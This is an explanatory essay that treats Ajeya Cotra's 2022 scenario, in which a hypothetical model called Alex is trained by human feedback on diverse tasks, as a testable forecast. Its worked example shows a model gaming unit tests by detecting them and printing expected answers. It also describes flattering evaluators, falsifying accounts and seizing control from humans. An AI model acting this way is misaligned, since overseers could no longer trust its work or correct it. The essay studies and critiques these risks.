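# The 2022 "human feedback on diverse tasks" training recipe as a testable forecast

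## What was the 2022 scenario, and what does a reader need to know to follow it?

Human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) is one way of building very capable AI. A company trains a single large model on many hard tasks at once, such as writing software, playing games and forecasting, and rewards it for scoring well on human ratings or other measures of performance. The researcher Ajeya Cotra introduced the name in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, a long essay published on 18 July 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk. It also appeared on Cold Takes, the blog of her manager, Holden Karnofsky. In the essay, a fictional company called Magma trains a model called Alex this way, and the story ends with copies of Alex trying to seize control from humans.

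Cotra was then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI risk research among other causes. She had joined as a research analyst in July 2016, according to the foundation. In September 2020, after more than a year's work, she posted a draft report forecasting when transformative AI might arrive, based on comparisons with biology, mainly with the human brain's computing power. She uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that could bring about a qualitatively different future, mainly by automating research in science and technology. According to 80,000 Hours, she led the foundation's grantmaking for technical AI safety in 2024. She now works on loss-of-control risks at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities.

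Cotra's 2022 essay addressed machine-learning researchers and the executives of AI companies. More and more of them believed that something like HFDT could work soon, yet many did not seem to expect a takeover if it did. A few researchers had told her that they thought such a training scenario was much more likely than she did, and much less dangerous. She therefore accepted their premise for the sake of argument and argued about what would follow. She worried that ordinary safety work would remove every fault that a customer or journalist could see, such as prejudiced speech or deleting a codebase, and that the model would then look ready for release. Even a company that cared a good deal about safety in general could make this mistake. Cotra thought that avoiding takeover would probably require measures aimed at takeover in particular, hence the "specific countermeasures" of the title,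 but she did not claim that it would be extremely hard. Karnofsky made much the same conditional claim for a general audience in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, also on Cold Takes.

### Some training vocabulary

A language model begins as a very large collection of random numbers, and training adjusts them. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in existing text, and its numbers are adjusted slightly to make the right word more likely next time. A phone keyboard does a much weaker version of this task when it suggests the next word of a message. Pretraining on a large part of the internet gives the model a great deal of knowledge, but it does not produce an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave a model fresh from pretraining the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush,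 then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and some facts about the calendar. A model with further training answered in two sentences, with Bush's dates in office, and stopped.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is one method for such further training. The model acts and receives a score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. Similarly, a dog that gets a biscuit whenever it sits will learn to sit, even if nobody shows it how.

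The reward is the number the scorer gives, which depends on what the scorer noticed. That may differ from what the scorer wanted, and much of Cotra's argument relies on this difference. A waiter's tips work the same way, since charm can raise them as surely as good service, and the money looks the same in either case.

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a chess game of any length. RL pushes the model towards behavior that maximizes the total reward over the episode.

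Developers can't write a program that scores a condolence letter or a piece of business advice, so for tasks like these they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is based on people's judgments. Training needs far more scores than people can quickly provide, so people compare a sample of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to predict how they would judge new ones. These predictions serve as the reward during training.

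*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company OpenAI used human feedback to fine-tune GPT-3, its large language model at the time. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate on a set of some 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each prompt in a set of 33,000, and a reward model learned from these rankings to score replies. If one reply scores d higher than another, the predicted probability that a contractor would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so equal scores give 50 per cent and a gap of 2 gives about 88 per cent. Finally, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning (RL) on another 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's score as the reward, with a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model. Each episode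 consisted of a single prompt and a single reply.

Contractors preferred the replies of a model trained with human feedback, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Ouyang and colleagues also found that the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. Cotra's scenario depends on judges making errors in the same direction, predictably enough for a model to exploit them. Disagreement alone isn't enough, because errors in different directions may average out.

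This was the state of the art in mid-2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar procedure at Anthropic, another AI company. Crowdworkers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and picked one of two replies at each turn, and Anthropic updated its models with the new judgments roughly every week. These systems were built for short written exchanges and were far from able to run a research project alone. Cotra proposed applying the same family of techniques to a much larger model and to far harder and more varied work.

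### Three assumptions

Cotra argues that takeover is more likely than not if three simplifying assumptions all hold.

The scenario assumes that "HFDT scales far", meaning that using human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) to train larger and larger models on more and harder tasks would eventually produce models that can advance frontier science and technology on their own, and that models would keep getting more powerful after that. Developers would keep the same high-level strategy and need to change only the size of the model and the nature of the tasks.

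"Racing forward" means that the companies aggressively try to train the most powerful and world-changing models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined if they tried. A company that stopped at a model that only imitates what people do, or excels in one narrow field, would not fit the assumption.

Under "naive safety effort", companies work hard to make their models behave safely in day-to-day situations, but take only the most basic and obvious actions to prevent a full-blown takeover. Magma therefore wants Alex to be honest, lawful and kind, and spends money on making it so.

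Cotra thought the scaling assumption was plausible but did not argue for it. She adopted the other two for clarity, without believing that they had to be true. In her experience, conversations about takeover often turned into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, or whether anyone would build such powerful systems at all. Fixing the companies' behaviour in advance let her ask what the training itself would produce.

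### Alex and Magma

Magma wants a model that can do whatever a scientist does at a desk with a computer. It trains this model, Alex, in a "lab setting" without direct internet access, where engineers can easily shut it down or go back to an older version. Human evaluators play a central part in setting the rewards, and they reward decent behaviour as well as good work. When Alex deceives someone, Magma's researchers change the rewards or add practice cases until the deception stops. Alex eventually passes every safety test they can set up.

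The same training makes Alex a creative planner. The tasks are too many and too varied for Alex to rely on memorised tricks, so the training favours an understanding of the world that carries over to new problems and an ability to make unexpected plans for distant goals. Magma intends this, because it is racing forward and wants a model that can find solutions its engineers would not have thought of.

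Alex also comes to know that it is a model in training, how its reward is determined, and what the people behind the reward are like. Cotra calls this situational awareness. She expects Alex to gain it from its work and its ratings rather than through a brilliant deduction. Magma wants Alex to do machine-learning research, which requires knowing how such training works, and every human rating carries a little information about the raters. She compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks.

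At this point the evaluators' mistakes begin to matter. Cotra imagines that the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and that Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun. Alex would probably have earned more reward by hiding the discovery than by announcing it. Modern evaluators have blind spots too, and Alex can also gain reward by flattering them, appearing diligent, or focusing on the parts of a job that people notice. Alex can see these opportunities, and its training pushes it towards reward. So it starts "playing the training game", which means knowingly doing whatever earns reward, even where that conflicts with what its designers intend. Wiser evaluators would remove some of these opportunities, but Cotra thinks Alex would then do whatever earned reward from them.

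By "incentivized" she means only that playing the game would bring Alex more reward than other patterns of behaviour would. She argues separately that training would find this pattern, and the scenario depends on both claims being true. The harm at this stage is modest. Students, advertisers and politicians are often less than honest when it benefits them, and this doesn't threaten civilisation. The later events depend on Alex having learned some strategy other than plain honesty and obedience, which it will continue to use outside the lab.

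Then Magma deploys Alex. Hundreds of thousands of copies, perhaps millions, gain access to the internet and work on chips, robots, medicines and AI itself. Their discoveries and earnings make more and better copies possible, so progress keeps speeding up. The researchers watching are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that has happened since. They can no longer tell whether a particular decision was good, so they base reward on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising.

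As humans lose control in this way, seizing power becomes Alex's best move. If Alex is after reward, controlling the machines that record it would let Alex keep its reward high indefinitely. If training has given it other motives, it could probably pursue those better too if humans were unable to retrain it or switch it off. Catching an early attempt would not protect Magma, because the obvious response, and the one a naive safety effort implies, is to give the attempt a large negative reward. Cotra expects that to make Alex more patient, because it would learn to avoid moves that humans could still punish, and they could not punish a swift, successful takeover.

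Cotra assumes that Magma trains Alex by HFDT to be competent and well behaved, and that this produces a generally capable, creative planner. She infers that, by default, Alex would probably develop situational awareness, play the training game and try to take control.

The premises describe a way of training, and companies have had more than four years to follow it or depart from it. Lambert, whose textbook runs up to September 2026, calls RLHF "just one piece" of the training after pretraining, alongside a newer kind of RL for tasks whose answers can be verified. In a 2026 post, Cotra noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing down RL training to improve safety after a wave of incidents with misaligned models, which fits poorly with the scenario's assumption of a company that only races forward. Such a departure could break a step in the argument, or leave the argument just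 as strong if the detail was there only to make the story easier to tell. Which parts of the training story can later practice confirm or refute, and how would that change the case for expecting a takeover?

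## How exactly was the model to be trained?

In Cotra's scenario, Magma wants Alex to handle email, join calls with collaborators, use engineering design software and mathematics packages, write programs and train other machine-learning models. Magma first trains Alex to predict, then to imitate people at their computers, and then uses reinforcement learning (RL) on a planned series of tasks. RL continues after deployment, with real research as the task.

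Magma does the lab training in one giant run, without reusing any earlier model. Cotra chose this mainly because it was easier to explain. For the same reason, she pretends that Alex sees an image of a screen and responds with a keystroke, although she expects a real system would use formats better suited to machines.

### Prediction and imitation

Alex is first trained to predict what comes next in many kinds of data, such as text and video. GPT-3 learned from text in much the same way, but Magma uses a more powerful model and harder, more varied data. Cotra thinks that variety discourages memorisation at this stage too. A model that had to predict only New York Times wedding announcements could memorise them, but to predict many kinds of writing accurately, it would need to learn general principles, such as how causes produce effects and how people think.

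Next, Magma trains Alex to take the action a person would take after seeing the same sequence of observations. The examples could come from screen recordings and logged keystrokes on Magma employees' laptops. By the end of this stage, Alex uses a computer roughly as a person would.

RL needs a start like this because RL works by making successful actions more common, so the model must already succeed sometimes. A model pressing 50 keys at random would type a given ten-character command about once in 100 million billion attempts. AlphaStar, a model that played the video game StarCraft, also learned by imitation before its RL began.

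Short accounts of the recipe tend to omit the imitation stage. Cotra herself went straight from prediction to feedback on many tasks when she was interviewed about the post on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. In the full recipe, Alex already behaves somewhat like a Magma employee after the imitation stage, before it has earned any reward.

### Episodes and rewards

RL divides Alex's work into timesteps. At each one, Alex receives an observation, takes an action (which can be to do nothing) and receives a new observation, sometimes with a reward. The reward may come from a human judgement, a game engine or another model's output. An episode is a sequence of these timesteps.

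Some episodes would be very long. In the post's separate *Appendices*, Cotra imagines one in which Alex investigates an odd phenomenon, thinks of hypotheses, runs experiments, settles on an explanation and writes a paper. She thinks such tasks could take many millions of timesteps, and sketches a memory system to handle them.

Training pushes Alex to maximise what Cotra calls "the (discounted) sum of future rewards up to the end of the current episode". She gives this in words only. The usual formula, which also appears in *RL Basics*, a set of notes on Stanford University's website, looks like this when written out term by term:

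Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗ rₙ

Here t is the current timestep, n is the last timestep of the episode, and rₜ is the reward at timestep t, which is zero if no reward arrives. The model is trained to maximize Gₜ, the total discounted reward from timestep t onwards. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a reward count for less the longer it takes to arrive. If γ is 1, all rewards count equally. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 timesteps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

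OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL*, an introduction for newcomers, calls this kind of total the "return". Cotra calls it "reward", so when she writes that Alex maximises reward, she means the total for the rest of the episode. Alex may therefore accept a low reward now for a higher one later.

Cotra doesn't give a value for γ, but very long episodes would generally require one very close to 1. At 0.99, a reward a million timesteps away would count for practically nothing, so Alex would learn nothing from whether the finished paper succeeded. For that reward to keep even 37 per cent of its value, γ would have to be 0.999999. Magma could also avoid the problem by giving smaller rewards along the way, if its evaluators could tell good intermediate work from bad.

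The sum Gₜ stops at the end of the episode, however long that is, so training doesn't directly favour plans whose benefits come in a later episode. Alex might still come to care about what happens afterwards, but the formula alone doesn't show whether training would produce that concern.

### A software task

Cotra attaches no numbers to her tasks, so the point values in this example are invented. Suppose Magma asks Alex for a program that removes duplicate entries from a customer list. Ten automatic tests are worth 6 points each, and a human reviewer can add up to 40 points for clear, well-organised code. If Magma catches Alex cheating, it subtracts 200 points. For now, let γ be 1, so timing makes no difference.

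Alex's honest program passes eight of the ten tests. Alex could also add a few lines that detect the other two tests and print the expected answers without solving the problem. Or it could leave the program as it is and add confident comments and tidy headings, which make the code look easier to maintain than it is.

| What Alex does | Tests | Reviewer | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 48 | 30 | 0 | 78 |
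| Cheats and gets away with it | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Cheats and is caught | 60 | 30 | −200 | −110 |
| Honest work, better presentation | 48 | 36 | 0 | 84 |

If Magma catches the cheat with probability p, cheating earns 90 − 200p points on average, against 78 for honest work, so cheating scores higher whenever p is below 6 per cent. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points lowers that threshold to 1.2 per cent. No penalty can lower it to zero, so an undetectable cheat would always score higher than honest work.

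Alex doesn't need to work any of this out. If it sometimes tries the cheat and Magma rarely catches it, the training algorithm will make cheating more common, because cheating scores higher on average. If Magma usually catches it, the algorithm will make cheating rarer.

The better-presented program earns 6 extra points at no risk, since it breaks no rule. Cotra said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast that people can judge whether code passes its tests more easily than whether it will be easy to maintain. Training therefore pushes Alex to pay more attention to whatever is easy to judge. The *Appendices* also discuss more blatant tricks, such as breaking into the website where evaluators enter their scores. Cotra was unsure how often Alex would try these in the lab, and considered them more speculative than softer ways of exploiting human bias.

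Discounting can weaken a penalty that arrives late. Suppose that γ is 0.999, the tests run at timestep 500, and an audit at timestep 2,000 of the same episode might uncover the cheat. From the start of the episode, the 12 extra points for cheating are worth about 7.3, and the 200-point penalty only about 27. With discounting, cheating increases the expected return unless the chance of getting caught is above 27 per cent.

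Magma can get round this by changing the recorded reward. In the *Appendices*, researchers who later discover bad behaviour replace the reward for that episode with a large negative one. If they enter the penalty at the timestep when the tests ran, the break-even chance returns to 6 per cent. The reward that matters is then the one left in the records after every correction, and Cotra expects Alex to learn to maximise it.

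### Five kinds of task

Magma's engineers design the series of tasks, and Cotra gives five examples, each introduced with a "maybe".

| Task | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|
| Mathematics puzzles, such as Olympiad problems | How close the answer is to correct, according to human judges, and how quickly Alex finds it |
| Games, such as chess, StarCraft, Go and poker | The score, the probability of winning, and whether the play looks sensible or intelligent to human experts |
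| Writing software | How efficiently the code runs, whether an interpreter, a compiler or a human reviewer finds bugs, and what evaluators think of the style |
| Answering questions | A positive reward if evaluators believe the answer was truthful or helpful, and a negative one if they believe it was false, overconfident or unhelpful |
| Business advice and product ideas | How promising the ideas sound to evaluators and how well things go when people act on them, with a negative reward for illegal or immoral plans |

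On the podcast she added advertising copy, film scripts, theorem proving and proposals for experiments in biology and machine learning.

The question-answering reward depends on what evaluators believe about an answer. If they are wrong about the facts, a true answer can lose points. A version of Alex trained by the Catholic Church, for example, would have been penalized for true answers about astronomy. Evaluators are much less likely to make this kind of mistake on the mathematics puzzles, though Cotra has people judge those answers too.

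Evaluators can tell at once whether a business idea sounds good, but it may take months to learn whether a product sells. Waiting for the sales figures would give Magma a better measure but far fewer training examples. Magma could get plenty of examples by relying on first impressions, but this would train Alex to make its ideas sound promising.

Some of the games let Alex cheat without the opponent noticing, and Magma may give it much less reward for winning by cheating than for losing honestly. This is part of the ordinary training, because Magma wants Alex to learn decent behaviour from the same tasks that teach it to play well.

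### Training after deployment

After deployment, Cotra writes, Alex's copies may be given not only internet access but also the power to spend money on trades, investments or hiring, and remote control of machinery for robotics research. Alex is deployed as a general-purpose scientist, and copies can later specialise, partly through further training.

That training uses the results of real work. Rewards could depend on how efficient Alex's chip designs are, how well the models it trains perform, whether experiments support its hypotheses, or how much money it makes for Magma per day. People also still give feedback. In her interview with the Future of Life Institute, Cotra gave the example of deciding how many toothbrushes to keep in a warehouse in Indiana, which people could no longer judge. Alex has an intuition for the right number, built from long experience, that no human shares, so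 Magma rewards Alex if the company made money that quarter.

In the lab, evaluators can look at how Alex wrote a program as well as whether it runs. They can learn much less about Alex's work from a quarterly profit. Alex might falsify the accounts, and in Cotra's story the people setting the reward would have little other evidence.

### What short summaries leave out

*Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe, shortens the recipe to pretraining plus human feedback on diverse tasks. This label is fair, but it can mislead readers about what would count as a departure from the recipe.

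Magma's rewards come partly from people and partly from automated signals, such as whether code compiles or how much computation a task uses. Cotra expected powerful models to learn from both. She put human judgement in the recipe's name because she expected it to be central, and because researchers disagreed more about its dangers. For some tasks, evaluators might rely entirely on an automatic measure, such as the score in a game. She compares them to a boss who judges an employee largely by sales figures. A company that rewards its model for passing automatic tests is therefore still following the recipe, provided that human judgement also plays a large part. Cotra doesn't say how large, which makes this one of the harder parts of the recipe to check.

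In the post, evaluators judge Alex's behaviour by "inspecting actions and their outcomes". Chess experts consider whether the moves make sense, programmers consider whether the code follows good practice, and a win by cheating can score below an honest loss. Magma therefore combines outcome-based reward, for the result, with process-based reward, for the steps taken to reach it. The *Appendices* list a possible safety measure beyond the baseline, in which evaluators would reward Alex mainly or entirely for following honest procedures, whether or not the result was good.

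When a task in lab training needs online material, Alex uses downloaded copies of parts of the internet instead of the live internet. Alex acts directly on the outside world only after deployment. Before then, it can have a little indirect influence if people act on its business advice. Cotra thought a model might plausibly escape during training but left this out of the story, so the story understates the danger in that respect.

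### Where baseline HFDT stops

Human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) is a broad strategy. Cotra uses "baseline" HFDT to mean the most straightforward version, which combines techniques that developers had already used to train leading models. They had used prediction to train the language models GPT-3 and PaLM and the image generator DALL-E. They had used human feedback to train models to follow instructions, answer questions by searching the internet and navigate a virtual environment. They had used automated rewards for even longer, to train bots that played video games.

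Alex's training differs from these in how hard and varied the tasks are, in the amount and quality of the data, and in the size and design of the model. Cotra thought that a team could start right away if it had a suitable untrained network, enough computing power, and the money to hire a huge number of people to write and evaluate tasks. The project would be enormous, but the team wouldn't need to learn to do anything fundamentally new.

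Cotra's baseline excludes direct feedback on a model's internal computation. Researchers might learn to read a model's "inner thoughts" and reward it for having the right ones, or they might penalise it for thinking too long, on the theory that lying takes longer than telling the truth. The second idea is close to something in the baseline, because Alex already gets more reward for solving mathematics puzzles quickly, and Cotra suggests computation as one measure of speed. Unlike the puzzle reward, which is for good performance, the penalty is an attempt to influence how the model thinks.

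Baseline training also excludes advanced forms of debate and amplification. These methods are meant to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, by breaking a hard-to-judge claim into smaller claims that are easier to judge. In debate, AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Cotra accepts that even baseline training would include simple versions of these methods. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the internet, arguably used a simple form of amplification. She uses "advanced" for versions that work so well that a model in training reliably can't find ways to deceive its supervisors.

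So for these methods the line depends on how well they work. A company could train every model with debate and still be on the baseline side if the models could fool the judges. Knowing that a company uses debate is therefore of little use without also knowing how often a dishonest model wins. When Cotra wrote the *Appendices*, she knew of only one systematic study of debate, which used people in place of models. It found that dishonest debaters often had a way to win.

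*Threat Model Literature Review* describes the line between baseline and non-baseline safety measures as sometimes unclear. It treats a measure as baseline if it changes the game that Alex is playing, and non-baseline if it changes Alex's motive for playing. But some measures on Cotra's non-baseline list don't clearly change the motive. One is to make a model believe that it could take control, and to select against models that try. A model that suspected a trap could pass this test by behaving well, and would still be playing the training game.

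Cotra's main post counts a strategy as outside the baseline if nobody had yet used it successfully to train a leading model. The complaint is fair if the two groups are instead divided by motive, but track record is much easier to check. Using track record also fixes the baseline at the middle of 2022, so a strategy that every company uses in 2026 can still be outside it.

Cotra names a few possible routes to transformative AI that don't use HFDT. A company could train many small models for specialised jobs and link them by hand, train with only automated rewards instead of human feedback, or program a transformative system by hand instead of training it. A company that took any of these routes would no longer have been following her recipe, whereas one that added a proven form of debate to Alex's training would have departed only from the baseline version.

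### The recipe's commitments

1. Magma trains one general model for all kinds of research, from scratch and in one giant run.
2. The model first learns to predict large amounts of varied data, and then to imitate people using computers. RL comes after both.
3. RL on many hard and varied tasks, together with the earlier stages, makes the model a capable researcher and a creative planner.
4. Some episodes are very long, and training maximises the discounted sum of rewards up to the end of the episode.
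5. The rewards combine human judgement with automatic measures, and human judgement is central.
6. Evaluators judge the model's visible actions as well as its results. They give no direct feedback on its internal computation.
7. Magma makes the model behave well by the same means, using rewards, penalties and extra training cases to remove any bad behaviour that its researchers notice.
8. In the lab, the model works with downloaded copies of parts of the internet. It acts directly on the outside world only after deployment.
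9. Training continues after deployment, with rewards that depend more and more on broad results such as profit.
10. Techniques that developers were already using by mid-2022 are enough to produce transformative AI, given a suitable model, harder and more varied tasks, and much more data and computing power.

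## Which statements were predictions, and which were suppositions?

Cotra wrote that the scenario "in this exact form is very unlikely to come to pass", and that she was leaving out many caveats because she was telling a story. Comparing every detail of the recipe with what companies later did would therefore count some of her suppositions as failed predictions.

### How firmly Cotra meant each statement

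Racing forward and naive safety effort were suppositions, but Cotra didn't think they were far-fetched. She was much less optimistic than the many safety researchers who hoped that companies would push ahead until their models became dangerous and then pause. She expected that if anyone could build enormously powerful AI, someone would race to do it, perhaps an authoritarian government, and everyone else would feel some pressure to build it first. Near the end of the essay, she says that racing forward might prove accurate. Naive safety effort might then be accurate in effect too, because the least cautious developers would be ahead.

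Those remarks are weak forecasts, separate from the suppositions. If every company paused in time, Cotra would have been too pessimistic about companies, but her argument about what happens when they don't pause would be unaffected.

She found "HFDT scales far" plausible, but she also said that HFDT may not work at all. For example, the necessary model might be too large to afford, developers might fail to create tasks that are hard and varied enough, or the training might run into technical problems.

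The claim that training makes Alex a creative planner is harder to classify. Cotra lists it among her premises, but she also gives reasons for it and thinks it highly likely if baseline HFDT produces a model as powerful as Alex, so it is a conditional forecast. A transformative system built by HFDT from many models, each able to plan only in its own narrow field, would count against it. Eric Drexler, a researcher who writes about future technology, had described a system of specialised models in his proposal Comprehensive AI Services, and Cotra accepted that a path other than HFDT might lead to such a system.

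Her forecast about the recipe is that HFDT is "a salient guess" for how developers might train transformative AI if it arrives within a few years, nothing unforeseen turns up, and researchers see no particular reason to do something much harder. She gave no probability. A salient guess is one that comes readily to mind, and it could be the best single guess available and still have only a 20 per cent chance of being right.

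Cotra put the chance of transformative AI within ten years of writing, by about July 2032, at more than 5 per cent. This forecast will be hard to score because it gives only a lower bound. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, that will count little against a forecast of 6 per cent. If it has, 6 per cent will look better than 1 per cent and much worse than 50 per cent, but "more than 5 per cent" covers both 6 and 50.

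Cotra calls her main claim about takeover "narrow, but strong". It is narrow because it applies only if all three assumptions hold, and strong because it then puts the chance of takeover above 50%. She also says she isn't confident it is right.

### What Cotra expected instead

Cotra's "mainline" view, the way she thought transformative AI was most likely to develop, differs from the story in several ways.

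| | The story | Cotra's mainline view |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Very fast; she often pictures the story in the late 2020s | Slower progress in AI capabilities |
| Number of models | One general scientist, whose copies can specialise later | More specialisation, with different models dividing the work |
| Source of the model's abilities | Mostly training in a controlled lab | Mostly many years of training on the experience of deployed predecessors |
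| Training and deployment | A fairly clean break between them | No real line between deploying today's model and training tomorrow's |
| Research just before a model like Alex | About as fast as in 2022 | Already faster, because weaker models are doing parts of it |

She told the less likely story partly because it was simpler. She also thought that the sooner transformative AI came, the more it would resemble the story. She expected the arguments about playing the training game to mostly carry over to the mainline case. The most important possible exception was that if there were many models almost as capable as Alex, they might supervise Alex better than people could. She thought turning that idea into a working plan would be far from easy.

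Cotra's mainline view is a forecast, so it can be wrong even where the story is right. If one general model does most kinds of work, the story will have been right on that point and her expectation of more specialisation will look mistaken. If a company trains each new model on how customers used the last one, the story's clean break between training and deployment will be false and her forecast will look correct. Neither result would show whether human judgement is central to the reward, because her mainline view doesn't mention the source of reward.

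Pace is the hardest part to check, because "slower" than the story gives no rate to measure. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 through 2027, avoided this problem by including numbers that could be graded later. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on those measures in 2025 had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Alex's story has no such milestones, so nobody can do the same calculation for it.

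Cotra's other forecasts do contain numbers, and they suggest that she tended to expect too little progress. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's retrospective on her 2020 forecasting report. He found her estimates close for company spending and the price of computing power, but far too low for improvements in algorithms, which were actually 200 per cent a year. In January 2026 she forecast how well AI would do at software engineering that year, and within two months she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative.

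This evidence is indirect because neither forecast is the one she made in 2022. But if progress is faster than she expected, then by her own reasoning the story's version of events is more likely than she thought.

### What a false condition does to the claim

Cotra's main claim gives a probability of takeover only for a world in which all three assumptions hold. If companies stop racing, or HFDT never produces a model that can do research, we don't find out what would have happened in that world. The claim is then much like a bet on a cancelled football match, which the bookmaker returns because there is no result.

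For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 0.2 chance that all three assumptions hold, and a 0.6 chance of takeover if they do. This route contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to the total probability of takeover. If the person then sees new evidence about how companies train their models and lowers the 0.2 to 0.02, the contribution falls to 0.012. The 0.6 doesn't change, because the evidence wasn't about what happens when the assumptions hold.

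The total also depends on what happens when they don't hold:

P(takeover) = P(C) × P(takeover | C) + P(not C) × P(takeover | not C)

C means that all three assumptions hold, and the vertical bar means "given that". With P(C) at 0.02, nearly all the probability is in the second half of the sum, so the total depends heavily on why the assumptions failed. If companies paused in time, the chance of takeover without C might be 0.02, for a total of about 3 per cent. If they instead found a different training method that was nearly as dangerous, it might be 0.5, for a total of about 50 per cent. Someone who knows that the recipe was wrong, but not what replaced it, therefore knows very little about the danger.

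The three assumptions aren't independent. Suppose HFDT has a 0.5 chance of scaling far, companies have a 0.5 chance of racing forward if it does, and racing companies have a 0.8 chance of making only a naive safety effort. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. Someone who used an overall chance of 0.4 for naive safety effort, forgetting that racing makes it more likely, would get 0.1, half the correct figure.

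Cotra never gave a probability for the three assumptions together, but in a LessWrong comment under *Without specific countermeasures*, she put her probability of doom from AI at about 25 per cent. If doom includes every AI takeover, she must have thought the three assumptions would probably not all hold, because otherwise the risk from this route alone would have exceeded 25 per cent.

Even if every condition were met, the result wouldn't settle the question. Suppose Cotra gives takeover a probability of 0.6, a critic gives it 0.1, and no takeover happens. That result is 2.25 times as probable on the critic's view (0.9 against 0.4), which is real but weak evidence for the critic. Cotra also says that HFDT would lead to takeover "eventually", with no deadline, so after any number of years without a takeover, a supporter can reply that the models aren't powerful enough yet.

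### How to make the statements checkable

In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people who use abstractions such as "fast versus slow takeoff" often talk past each other, and that they could clear up some confusion by each describing a particular story. Cotra's story helped in this way by giving optimists something definite to disagree with. But a storyteller has to fill in details whether or not she believes them, so a story is a poor guide to what its author would bet on.

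To check a loose statement, we need a measurable criterion, a source of evidence, a date, and a result that would count against it. For example, the statement that human judgement is central to the reward could refer to a share of the episodes or a share of the work. A developer might use 1,000 conversations in which the model writes 1,000 words each, judged by people, and 100 programming tasks in which it writes 100,000 words each, judged by automatic tests. Human judgement would then supply the reward for 91 per cent of the episodes but only 9 per cent of the words. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the data could conclude either that human judgement was central or that it was not.

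The criteria below apply to the three companies with the highest-ranked public models, using documents published by 1 December 2026. Cotra set no thresholds, so these criteria are one reading of her words.

| Loose statement | Measure and threshold | Source | Result against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement is central to the reward | Share of RL computing power spent on tasks where people, or models trained on their judgements, help set the reward: at least a quarter | Technical reports and system cards (the safety documents that companies publish with new models) | Less than a tenth |
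| Some training tasks are very long | Time a human expert would need for the longest RL tasks: at least a working week | Technical reports and papers on training | No task longer than a working day |
| The tasks are varied | Number of Cotra's five kinds of task on which one model receives RL: at least four | Technical reports | Two or fewer, or a separate model for each kind |
| RL does much to make the model capable | RL's share of all training computing power: at least a tenth, with a clear gain on research tasks | Technical reports, and tests of models before and after RL | Less than a hundredth, with little or no gain |
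| Companies use only baseline safety training | No feedback on internal computation, and no debate or similar method that reliably prevents models from deceiving their supervisors | System cards and safety papers | A documented use of either in training a leading model |

Results between the two thresholds leave a statement undecided, and so does a lack of public information. Companies keep many details of their training secret, so a report that doesn't mention week-long tasks is not evidence that the company never used them.

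Tests of finished models don't fill that gap, because they measure what a model can do after training. METR, for example, measures a task's difficulty by the time a human expert would take to complete it, and rates models by the length of task they can manage. That would be the right unit for Cotra's claim about long tasks, but a model that succeeds at a long task might have learned from many short ones.

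Statements that sound definite can also turn out to be imprecise. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After news that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had been wrong. When she came to score the prediction in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found it more ambiguous than she had assumed. Her 2022 statements about training are much less precise than that prediction.

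### What would have changed her mind?

According to *Appendices*, Cotra most wanted someone to show her a flaw in the argument. For example, they might show that training naturally tends to produce well-behaved models, strongly enough to outweigh the extra reward for playing the training game, or that Alex would carry habits rather than goals from training into the outside world.

Cotra knew that optimists would prefer to discuss experiments, but admitted that she could name few realistic near-term ones that would change her view very much. The models of 2022 lacked the creativity and situational awareness to play the training game, so their failure to play it showed little. She compared the problem to that of aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land in ten years and have only mice to experiment on. They could learn little from the mice about whether humans would conquer them. Cotra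 called the comparison deliberately extreme and thought that small models offered much more hope than mice, but she took the comparison more seriously than most machine-learning researchers seemed to.

She did describe one kind of result that would probably move her a lot:

1. Researchers show that a pretrained model has some ability, such as recognising red. It might correctly predict the colour of strawberries and stop signs.
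2. They describe RL that ought to encourage the model to use that ability, such as a reward each time it approaches a red object.
3. They predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead. They might say that it will approach purple objects, because training finds "seek purple" more natural.
4. They run the training and turn out to be right.

Recognising red stands for a model's ability to work out what will earn reward, and approaching purple stands for being honest when honesty earns less reward. Cotra thought that anyone who expects a powerful model to stay honest in that position is claiming to know a specific way that training reliably falls short of the highest reward. She wanted to see researchers make many successful predictions of this kind in different domains. She expected most people, including optimists, to think this would be very hard.

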